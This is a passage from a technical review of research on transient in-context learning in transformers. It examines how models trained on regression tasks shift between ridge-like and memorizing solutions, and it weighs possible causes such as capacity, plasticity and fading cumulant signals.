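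The team trained 11 models for each setup, one for each power of two from M = 4 to M = 4,096, and each pool of M tasks included all the smaller pools. They tested all 27 combinations of D (8, 12 and 16), K (16, 32 and 64) and three feed-forward layer widths. The noise variance was D/256, or about 0.03 at D = 8, a quarter of the value that Carroll and colleagues used.

The runs reproduced the known pattern. For example, at M = 64 with D = 8 and K = 32, the distance to ridge shrank and then grew.

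For each combination, the team fitted α, β and γ to the predictions of all 11 models at many checkpoints. They fitted on 80% of the pairs of N and M and used the other 20% to check the fit. Fitting a separate mixing weight to every pair would often have required more than 900 parameters instead of three.

In regression, the mixture's predictions had an average R² of 0.97 with the transformer's outputs. This fit is stronger evidence for the mixture in short contexts than in long ones, because the two predictors already agree closely on training tasks when the context is long. If R² is the share of variance explained, then by a rough calculation at D = 8 and M = 128, ridge alone would explain about 80% of the variance in dMMSE's predictions at K = 16 and about 96% at K = 64.

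The team also compared the mixing weight with the relative distance, a measure that runs from 0, when the transformer matches ridge, to 1, when it matches dMMSE:

$$d_{\text{rel}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{d(f,\text{ridge}) - d(f,\text{dMMSE})}{d(\text{ridge},\text{dMMSE})}\right).$$

Here f is the transformer and d is the mean squared difference between two sets of predictions. In regression, d_rel had a correlation of 0.99 with the fitted weight. Wurgaft and colleagues point out that they did not fit the formula to these distances. But with squared differences, d_rel is exactly the mixing weight that brings the weighted average of the two predictors closest to the transformer's output. This follows from writing f as a point on the line between the two predictors plus a part at right angles to it. The correlation therefore shows that three parameters capture how the best mixing weight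 depends on N and M, which is a real achievement. It doesn't show how far the transformer lies from the line, because the right-angled part cancels out of d_rel.

The held-out pairs are also an easy test if the team scattered them over the grid, because the fit would then include neighbours of each one. Predicting runs with much larger M or much longer training would be a harder test.

The formula predicts that at any finite M, all the weight eventually moves to dMMSE, but the transformers in the grid often levelled off short of it. Lowering the learning rate during training sometimes removed this plateau. In regression, this worked with a warm-up of 500 steps but not with one of 5,000. The formula has no term for the learning rate schedule, so it can't predict these differences.

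### How the time to transience grows with M

Wurgaft and colleagues define the time of transience as the step N* at which the transformer is halfway between the two predictors. This is later than the critical time. Setting η to zero gives

$$N^* = \left[\frac{\log 2\,\bigl(C_{\text{dMMSE}}^{\,\beta} - C_{\text{ridge}}^{\,\beta}\bigr)}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

As M grows, the numerator rises because dMMSE has more tasks to store, and the denominator falls because ridge becomes nearly as accurate. The exponent 1/(1−α) is above 1, so it magnifies both effects.

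The team describes the predicted growth as faster than linear, but that depends on the fitted parameters. If the complexity of dMMSE is proportional to M and much larger than that of ridge, and ΔL stays constant, N* grows as M to the power β/(1−α). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.3, for instance, the power would be 0.6, and growth could be faster than linear only if ΔL shrank as M increased (calculated).

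They tested the prediction on balls and urns, not on regression. To see the change at M = 256 and M = 512, they had to train for 2 million and 10 million steps, with a learning rate that decayed throughout. The observed times grew faster than linearly with M, as predicted, but the last two points did not fit the curve because the transformers' shift towards memorizing was slower than the formula predicted.

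For regression, the mixture maps cover the halfway points that fall within 100,000 steps, and the close fit suggests that the formula predicts most of them about right. A separate plot of predicted against observed times, with runs long enough to include large M, would test the formula properly. The critical times of Carroll and colleagues are a poor substitute because they mark the start of the change and come from runs with different noise, batch size and learning rate.

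### What the other two settings add

The same formula fits the balls-and-urns problem and a classification problem about as well as it fits regression. The balls-and-urns transformers had only one layer and never formed induction heads, but they also generalized for a time and then memorized. This is good evidence that the fading does not depend on one particular mechanism.

The classification experiments also exposed the weakness of the complexity measure. In some runs with 16-dimensional items, the transformers memorized small pools of items much more readily than the compressed code lengths implied. The team corrected the fit by multiplying the generalizing predictor's code length by five. They disclose the change and limit it to three setups, but a measure that needs such a correction cannot predict which solution will be simpler for a transformer.

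Transformers with wider feed-forward layers memorized more, and the fitted β fell exponentially as the width grew. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that larger models penalize complexity less. But the formula does not predict this trend, because they refit β for each width.

### Accounts based on competing mechanisms

Other researchers attribute the fading to a contest between parts of the network. Three such accounts rest on experiments other than regression:

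- **Markov chains.** Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, trained transformers on sequences from a finite set of Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. They described the outputs as a mixture of four predictors, fitting the weights separately at each stage of training and each number of chains.
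- **A simplified classification task.** Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization during in-context learning*, found a competition between a memorizing and a generalizing solution and analysed the training equations to explain how generalization could be temporary.
- **Competition with shared parts.** Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found that in-context learning gave way to a hybrid strategy that relies on both the context and the weights. The two strategies compete, but they share sub-circuits, and in-context learning emerged quickly only while the hybrid was slowly developing.

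The mixture account draws on the first of these, and Lubana, Park and Tanaka worked on both it and the Markov chain study. It adds a formula for the weights, which reduces the number of fitted values and offers a reason why the weights change. Wurgaft and colleagues think their trade-off drives the competition observed in the mechanistic studies.

The findings of Singh and colleagues fit this explanation less well. In a mixture, increasing one predictor's weight decreases the other's, so the formula cannot represent a memorizing strategy that helps a generalizing one to emerge. Whether anything like this happens in regression is unknown.

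### Does a good fit mean that the network contains two predictors?

Turnbull and Simon describe the mixture studies as explaining transience by "a linear combination of the memorizing and generalizing solutions", and stress that their own theory doesn't fit curves to training runs. The implied criticism is partly fair, because the mixture formula takes ridge and dMMSE as given and needs trained transformers to set its parameters, while the kernel theory derives the order of learning from the task.

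*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* came out before the objection was made, but it answers part of it. Three parameters for 11 training runs leave little room for overfitting, and removing any one of them makes the fit worse. The paper does not claim to explain how a transformer weighs solutions when it processes a context, and an appendix leaves that to future work. The objection is therefore stronger against the idea that the network computes two predictions and averages them, because the fit is too weak to establish that.

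The earlier example with one coefficient shows why. The training tasks are 1.0 and −0.5, σ² is 0.25, and the context has four examples. We can compare an equal average of ridge and dMMSE with a predictor that runs dMMSE but assumes a noise variance of 1.18. The second predictor has no ridge component and only weights the training tasks more evenly than it should.

| Average label in the context | Equal average of ridge and dMMSE | dMMSE with overestimated noise |
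|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (training task) | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| −0.5 (training task) | −0.49 | −0.47 |
| 0.6 (new task) | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 0.35 (new task) | 0.60 | 0.44 |

All four rows are calculated from the formulas. The two networks would be almost impossible to tell apart on the training tasks or on the new task 0.6, but a task near the midpoint between the training tasks would distinguish them clearly. The published fits use only sequences from training tasks, and Wurgaft and colleagues list the extension to new tasks as an important next step. The lack of fits on new tasks is a serious gap for transient ridge, because behaviour on new tasks defines the phenomenon.

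New tasks would also test the Bayesian part of the account. The mixing weight depends on N and M but not on the context, whereas a learner with two priors, one Gaussian and one over the training tasks, would update its belief in each as it saw more examples. With D = 8, M = 128 and σ² = 0.125, I roughly estimate that fifteen examples from a new task would typically favour the Gaussian prior by a factor of more than e¹⁰⁰. Such a learner would therefore return to ridge on new tasks and lose almost no generality, even if training had left it almost certain of dMMSE. Trained transformers do lose generality, so a fixed weight matches their behaviour more closely, but it is an odd thing for a Bayesian learner to have.

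Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, examined the internal connections of two-layer transformers trained on Markov chains. They replaced the signal along one connection at a time with its average over a batch and measured how much the output changed. The connections that mattered formed a different circuit in each phase of training.

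When the number of chains is moderate, the transformer first generalizes and then gradually shifts to memorizing. While it generalizes, the second attention layer looks up what followed earlier occurrences of the current state. When it memorizes, that layer pools information from the whole sequence into a representation of which chain produced it, and later layers use this to recall the chain's transition probabilities. Whether the transformer memorizes directly or generalizes first depends on which circuit forms faster, so the generalizing solution can come first even if it is not simpler.

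This is the best evidence that the two predictors can correspond to separate mechanisms. The separation is incomplete, though, because the first attention layer attends to the previous state in both phases. Gibson and colleagues also show with a minimal model that the memorizing type of circuit can generalize under certain architectures, so outputs that match a generalizing predictor are not enough to identify the circuit that produced them. The mechanisms in regression transformers may be different, because ridge needs something like a matrix inverse and looking up earlier states would not help.

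Separate circuits aren't necessary for the ridge-like solution to fade, either. Turnbull and Simon's random-feature networks approached ridge and then left it, even though their features were frozen. One could fit a mixture of ridge and dMMSE to those networks too, but a good fit would not mean they contained two circuits.

Their transformer experiment with altered task pools is a more direct challenge, because the mixture formula makes a prediction about it. M is the same for every pool and the loss gap is almost the same, so only the code length of dMMSE could change N*. A symmetric pool takes about half the storage, so the formula predicts earlier memorization, or no change if the compression software misses the symmetry, but the transformers memorized later. Refitting α, β and γ for each pool could make the formula match this delay, but the formula would not explain it.

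## Why the ridge-like solution survives when there are many tasks

All three explanations of the ridge-like phase imply that the transformer should eventually approach dMMSE, because dMMSE has a lower training loss than ridge at every finite M. Yet Carroll and colleagues' transformers trained on 362 or more tasks stayed near ridge, although moving to dMMSE would have reduced their loss a lot. With 362 tasks, dMMSE usually identifies the right one after about four examples, when ridge's squared error is still about 4. By a rough calculation, dMMSE's squared error averaged over 16 positions is about 0.6 lower than ridge's, a difference of about five times the noise variance.

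Carroll and colleagues suggest that gradient-based training may not follow the Bayesian trade-off, but this doesn't explain why the ridge-like solution survives unless we know what training follows instead. Their other proposed causes are easier to test. Turnbull and Simon's work suggests another possible cause, which is that the training signal weakens as the number of tasks M grows.

### Too little training

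Raventós and colleagues tested whether longer training would make more models specialise. They trained their small transformer, which has 4 layers and 64 numbers per token, on batches of 512 sequences for either 500,000 or 2 million steps. The threshold stayed at about 2^11.5 (roughly 2,900) tasks.

They also recorded the step at which each model was closest to ridge. This is the critical time if they measured the distance on new tasks, as the paper's text states, but a figure caption gives training tasks. With M tasks, for M up to 2¹⁰, this step grew in proportion to M^0.47, so doubling the number of tasks delayed it by about 39% (calculated from the exponent). With more than 2¹⁰ tasks, the distance to ridge kept falling until the end of training, even in the 2-million-step runs.

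If time were the only obstacle, four times as many steps should have allowed a turn with about 19 times as many tasks, given the exponent of 0.47. But this estimate ignores the learning rate, which rose over the first 250,000 steps and then fell to zero. If the turns came during the rise, the sum of the learning rates up to the turn grew almost in proportion to M. That sum over the whole run was four times as large in the longer run, so the threshold should still have risen about 4.4-fold, to roughly 2^13.6 tasks (all calculated).

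In the base model, similarly, doubling the number of steps from 500,000 to 1 million put the threshold in the same place as doubling the batch size. Runs with 128, 256 and 512 sequences per batch also ended with the same behaviour when they trained on the same total number of sequences. That total therefore matters more than how training divides it into steps, at least over this fourfold range of batch sizes.

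The runs of Carroll and colleagues support the same conclusion. For pools of 362 to 724 tasks, the loss on new tasks was lowest between steps 28,300 and 39,900, which left at least 110,000 steps for the models to specialise. Their learning rate stayed constant after the warm-up, so a decaying learning rate can't be the only reason that models stay near the ridge solution.

Too little training may still explain why the models with 182 and 256 tasks stayed ridge-like, and it could also matter far above the threshold. In the longest runs of Raventós and colleagues, models saw about 250,000 sequences per task at M = 2¹² but only 31,000 at M = 2¹⁵ (calculated). The second figure is lower than the number per task that any model with a clear detour in Carroll and colleagues' runs had seen when it turned away from the ridge-like solution. However long a run is, it cannot rule out that the model would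 leave the ridge-like solution later.

The same team also compared the weights of trained networks. For each M they trained four small transformers that shared their initial weights and all other randomness but had different tasks. They then measured the loss barrier between a network with weights w₁, trained on M tasks, and a network with weights w₂, trained on unlimited tasks:

$$\text{barrier} = L\Bigl(\frac{w_1+w_2}{2}\Bigr) - \frac{L(w_1)+L(w_2)}{2},$$

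where L is the training loss on the M tasks. The barrier was small from about 2¹³ tasks upward and large below that. Networks trained on many tasks therefore seem to settle in the same low-loss region as networks for which ridge is the optimum. This describes where they end up, but a network that had merely not left yet would look the same.

### Limited capacity

Training can favor dMMSE over ridge only if the transformer can approximate dMMSE well enough to get a lower loss. For any fixed network, there must be some number of tasks M at which it can't. Carroll and colleagues note that in their case this would have to happen at about 256 tasks. That seems low for a network with 2.65 million weights, since even 362 tasks have only 2,896 coefficients, about 0.1% of the number of weights (calculated).

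Raventós and colleagues hypothesize that storage capacity limits their small model but not their base model. When they varied one property at a time, more layers or a wider embedding (more numbers per token) raised the small model's threshold, but a wider embedding made no difference to the base model's. Comparing the two models alone would suggest that storage limits both, because the base model has about eight times as many weights as the small one (calculated assuming GPT-2's usual feed-forward layers) and its threshold, near 2^14.5 tasks, is also eight times higher. In the four networks of Carroll and colleagues, the threshold rose only slightly with size.

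The dimension experiments are the best evidence against a storage limit. Raventós and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer with 256 numbers per token on tasks of different dimensions, always with K = 2D. The threshold was roughly 2¹⁴ tasks at D = 8, 2¹⁵ at D = 16 and 2¹⁶ at D = 32. A pool at the threshold contains about 131,000 coefficients at D = 8 and 2.1 million at D = 32 (calculated). At D = 32, extra training just below the threshold still moved this network towards dMMSE, so a lack of room for the coefficients can't be what stopped it from moving towards dMMSE at D = 8.

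Those runs also raised the noise variance in proportion to D, to keep the signal-to-noise ratio constant. (The appendix lists the values as variances, but they must be standard deviations, because they start at 0.5 and the variance at D = 8 is 0.25.) The team never varied the noise alone, so its effect on the threshold is unknown. Lower noise should favour memorizing, since each example then gives more information about the task, at most 3.0 bits at σ² = 0.125 compared with 2.5 bits at 0.25 (calculated). Carroll and colleagues used the lower noise and still found a much lower threshold, so noise probably doesn't explain the difference between the two studies.

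Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, had a clearer effect. As Raventós and colleagues increased it over three orders of magnitude, the threshold fell consistently. Stronger weight decay also made the models above the threshold match ridge less closely.

Weight decay can explain this result. It acts roughly like a penalty on large weights added to the average loss, and unlike a Bayesian prior, it doesn't lose influence as the data accumulate. If a network needs larger weights to implement dMMSE than ridge, then above some M the reduction in loss from dMMSE is smaller than the added penalty, and ridge becomes the better solution even with unlimited training.

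Raventós and colleagues suggest that training implicitly regularizes the model, with the same effect as weight decay, even when no weight decay is used. This might explain why Carroll and colleagues, who trained without weight decay, also found a threshold in the number of tasks, but neither team identified any such regularization or measured its strength.

### Loss of plasticity

A network loses plasticity when earlier training makes it less able to learn something new. Carroll and colleagues suggest that their transformers may be able to switch solutions easily only for a limited period, and then change more slowly or hardly at all.

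The evidence is that the critical time rises with the number of tasks M, while the late fall in the LLC happens at about the same stage of training in all the models. The two begin to overlap when M is very roughly at the task diversity threshold. In the earlier study by Hoogland and colleagues, many weights collapsed to zero during a similar fall, which could make further changes difficult. If so, a model trained on few tasks would turn towards dMMSE before the collapse, while a model trained on many tasks would reach its critical time too late to do so.

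This is suggestive at best. All the models share the fall, so there is only one coincidence to explain, and it comes mainly from one random seed. Carroll and colleagues infer the collapse from the LLC and from its resemblance to the earlier study, which used a much smaller network. They report no test of whether their own networks had become harder to train.

Some results also suggest that the models do not lose plasticity completely. The models with 182 and 256 tasks were still changing at the end of training, long after their critical times, so they had at most slowed down. In the balls-and-urns problem, transformers with 512 urns moved towards memorizing during runs of 10 million steps, so at least in that problem, a long stay near a generalizing solution was not permanent.

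### A signal that fades with more tasks

The polynomial explanation has a more specific reason for the delay. A network near ridge can specialise only by using the higher cumulants of the task pool, and these shrink as M grows. For a random Gaussian pool, the third and fourth cumulants have typical sizes of

$$\sqrt{\frac{D(D+1)(D+2)}{M}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{\frac{D(D+1)(D+2)(D+3)}{M}},$$

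measured as the square root of the sum of their squared entries (calculated). At D = 8 and M = 256 this gives 1.7 and 5.6, close to the values that Turnbull and Simon report for their random pools.

| M (at D = 8) | Third cumulant | Fourth cumulant | Loss reduction from one weak term, relative to M = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1.7 | 5.6 | 1 |
| 362 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 0.71 |
| 4,096 | 0.42 | 1.4 | 0.06 |
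| 32,768 | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.008 |

The last column follows from the kernel theory, in which learning a single term lowers the loss in proportion to the square of its cumulant, and so to 1/M. Between 128 and 362 tasks, the gain from the first term beyond ridge falls by about two-thirds, while the total gain from reaching dMMSE falls by only about a third (calculated). The loss could therefore be nearly flat around a network near ridge even when a much lower loss exists elsewhere.

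The cumulant experiment with transformers supports this explanation, because the models took longer to memorize pools with smaller cumulants. But a fading signal should lengthen the delay gradually, and Raventós and colleagues saw the power law for the turn break down abruptly. A fading signal also makes it hard to explain the change between 256 and 362 tasks in Carroll and colleagues' runs, since the cumulants differ by only 16%.

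The fading signal and the loss of plasticity could combine. If a weaker signal delays the model's move away from ridge until the network is less adaptable, a modest increase in M could determine whether the model leaves ridge at all. This would explain how a gradual weakening of the signal could produce a fairly sharp threshold in M, but nobody has tested it.

### Linear attention as a limiting case

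A single layer of linear attention stays general for a simpler reason, because it cannot express dMMSE. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* reduces such a layer to a formula. In the notation used here, its prediction for a new input x after K examples is

$$\hat y = x\cdot\Bigl(\Gamma\,\frac{D}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} y_i x_i + v\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} y_i^2\Bigr).$$

Training adjusts only the D × D matrix Γ and the vector v, and no values of Γ and v can reproduce dMMSE's exponential weighting of the training tasks.

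The layer can still specialise to the directions spanned by the training tasks. If M is below D, M random tasks span only M directions, so a fraction 1 − M/D of a new task's squared length typically lies outside that span. Once M reaches D, the training tasks span all D directions.

The theory makes this exact in the limit where D goes to infinity, K and M grow in proportion to D, and the number of training sequences grows in proportion to D², which is about the number of weights. The derivation uses random matrix theory, and some steps are heuristic, but simulations agree with the results. The paper appeared in *PNAS* in 2025.

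Letey (2025), in *Solvable Model of In-Context Learning Using Linear Attention*, gives a simplified version of the main result. With very long contexts and many training sequences, the error on new tasks exceeds the error on training tasks by

$$\Bigl(1+\frac{\sigma^2}{1+\sigma^2}\Bigr)\Bigl(1-\frac{M}{D}\Bigr) \quad\text{if } M<D,$$

and by nothing if M > D. The inputs here have variance 1/D, so a noiseless label has variance 1. For D = 8, M = 4 and σ² = 0.25, the gap is 0.6 (calculated). The same gap for dMMSE closes extremely slowly as M grows.

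At shorter context lengths, the transition is smooth. When M < D, a longer context can raise the layer's error on new tasks. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* shows this for M/D = 0.5 and 0.75, where the error is lowest at a moderate context length.

The team also trained 2-layer transformers with ordinary attention, using D = 20, K = 100, σ² = 0.01 and a fixed set of 20,000 sequences. These models also changed from dMMSE-like to ridge-like errors near M = D, or about 20 tasks. That is far below the thresholds in the other studies, probably because memorizing the tasks had almost no benefit here. The loss included only the prediction after all 100 examples, when the error of least squares is about 0.0025 above the noise (calculated), so dMMSE could reduce the error by at most that amount.

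The theory therefore gives the number of tasks a model needs before it can learn a general method. A full transformer trained on short contexts must also keep using that method later. Linear attention meets this second condition automatically when M > D, so it can't explain why more capable networks also meet it.

Letey notes another limit of the theory, which assumes that training and test tasks come from the same isotropic distribution, with equal variance in every direction. Letey, Lu and Pehlevan (2025) study how well the two sets of tasks match in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Model for In-Context Learning by Linear Attention*. Even a pool drawn from the test distribution matches it imperfectly when M is small. At D = 8, the calculated variance of 16 tasks typically ranges from about 0.1 in one direction to 2.9 in another, compared with about 0.7 to 1.3 for 362 tasks. A model that learns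 the covariance of a small pool will therefore approximate ridge poorly on new tasks, even before it memorizes anything.

### Experiments that could separate the causes

Training for longer would not settle the matter, because a model that stays near ridge for ten times as many steps could do so for any of these reasons. Three changes to the runs of Carroll and colleagues would be more informative, all with a pool of 512 tasks, which is above the threshold:

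1. **Start from a memorizing network.** Train on 128 tasks until the model matches dMMSE, then enlarge the pool in small steps to 512. The nested pools make this easy.
2. **Shrink the pool.** Take the finished ridge-like network and continue training on 64 of its 512 tasks.
3. **Make the pool less Gaussian.** Choose 512 tasks with the same mean and covariance as before but larger third and fourth cumulants, and train from the start.

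| Cause | Start from a memorizing network | Shrink the pool to 64 tasks | Larger higher cumulants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little training | stays near dMMSE | specialises | little change |
| Limited capacity | falls back towards ridge | specialises | stays near ridge |
| Loss of plasticity | stays near dMMSE, if it can still absorb new tasks | stays near ridge | specialises only if the turn comes early enough |
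| Fading signal | stays near dMMSE | specialises | leaves ridge |

The second experiment is the easiest to run, since it needs only a saved checkpoint and a fresh model trained on the same 64 tasks for comparison. If the ridge-like network specialises as quickly as the fresh model, loss of plasticity is unlikely to be the cause. The first experiment tests capacity most directly, because a network that approximates dMMSE well at M = 512 has enough capacity to represent that solution. If that network also has a lower training loss than the ridge-like one, the cause must lie in how training finds solutions.
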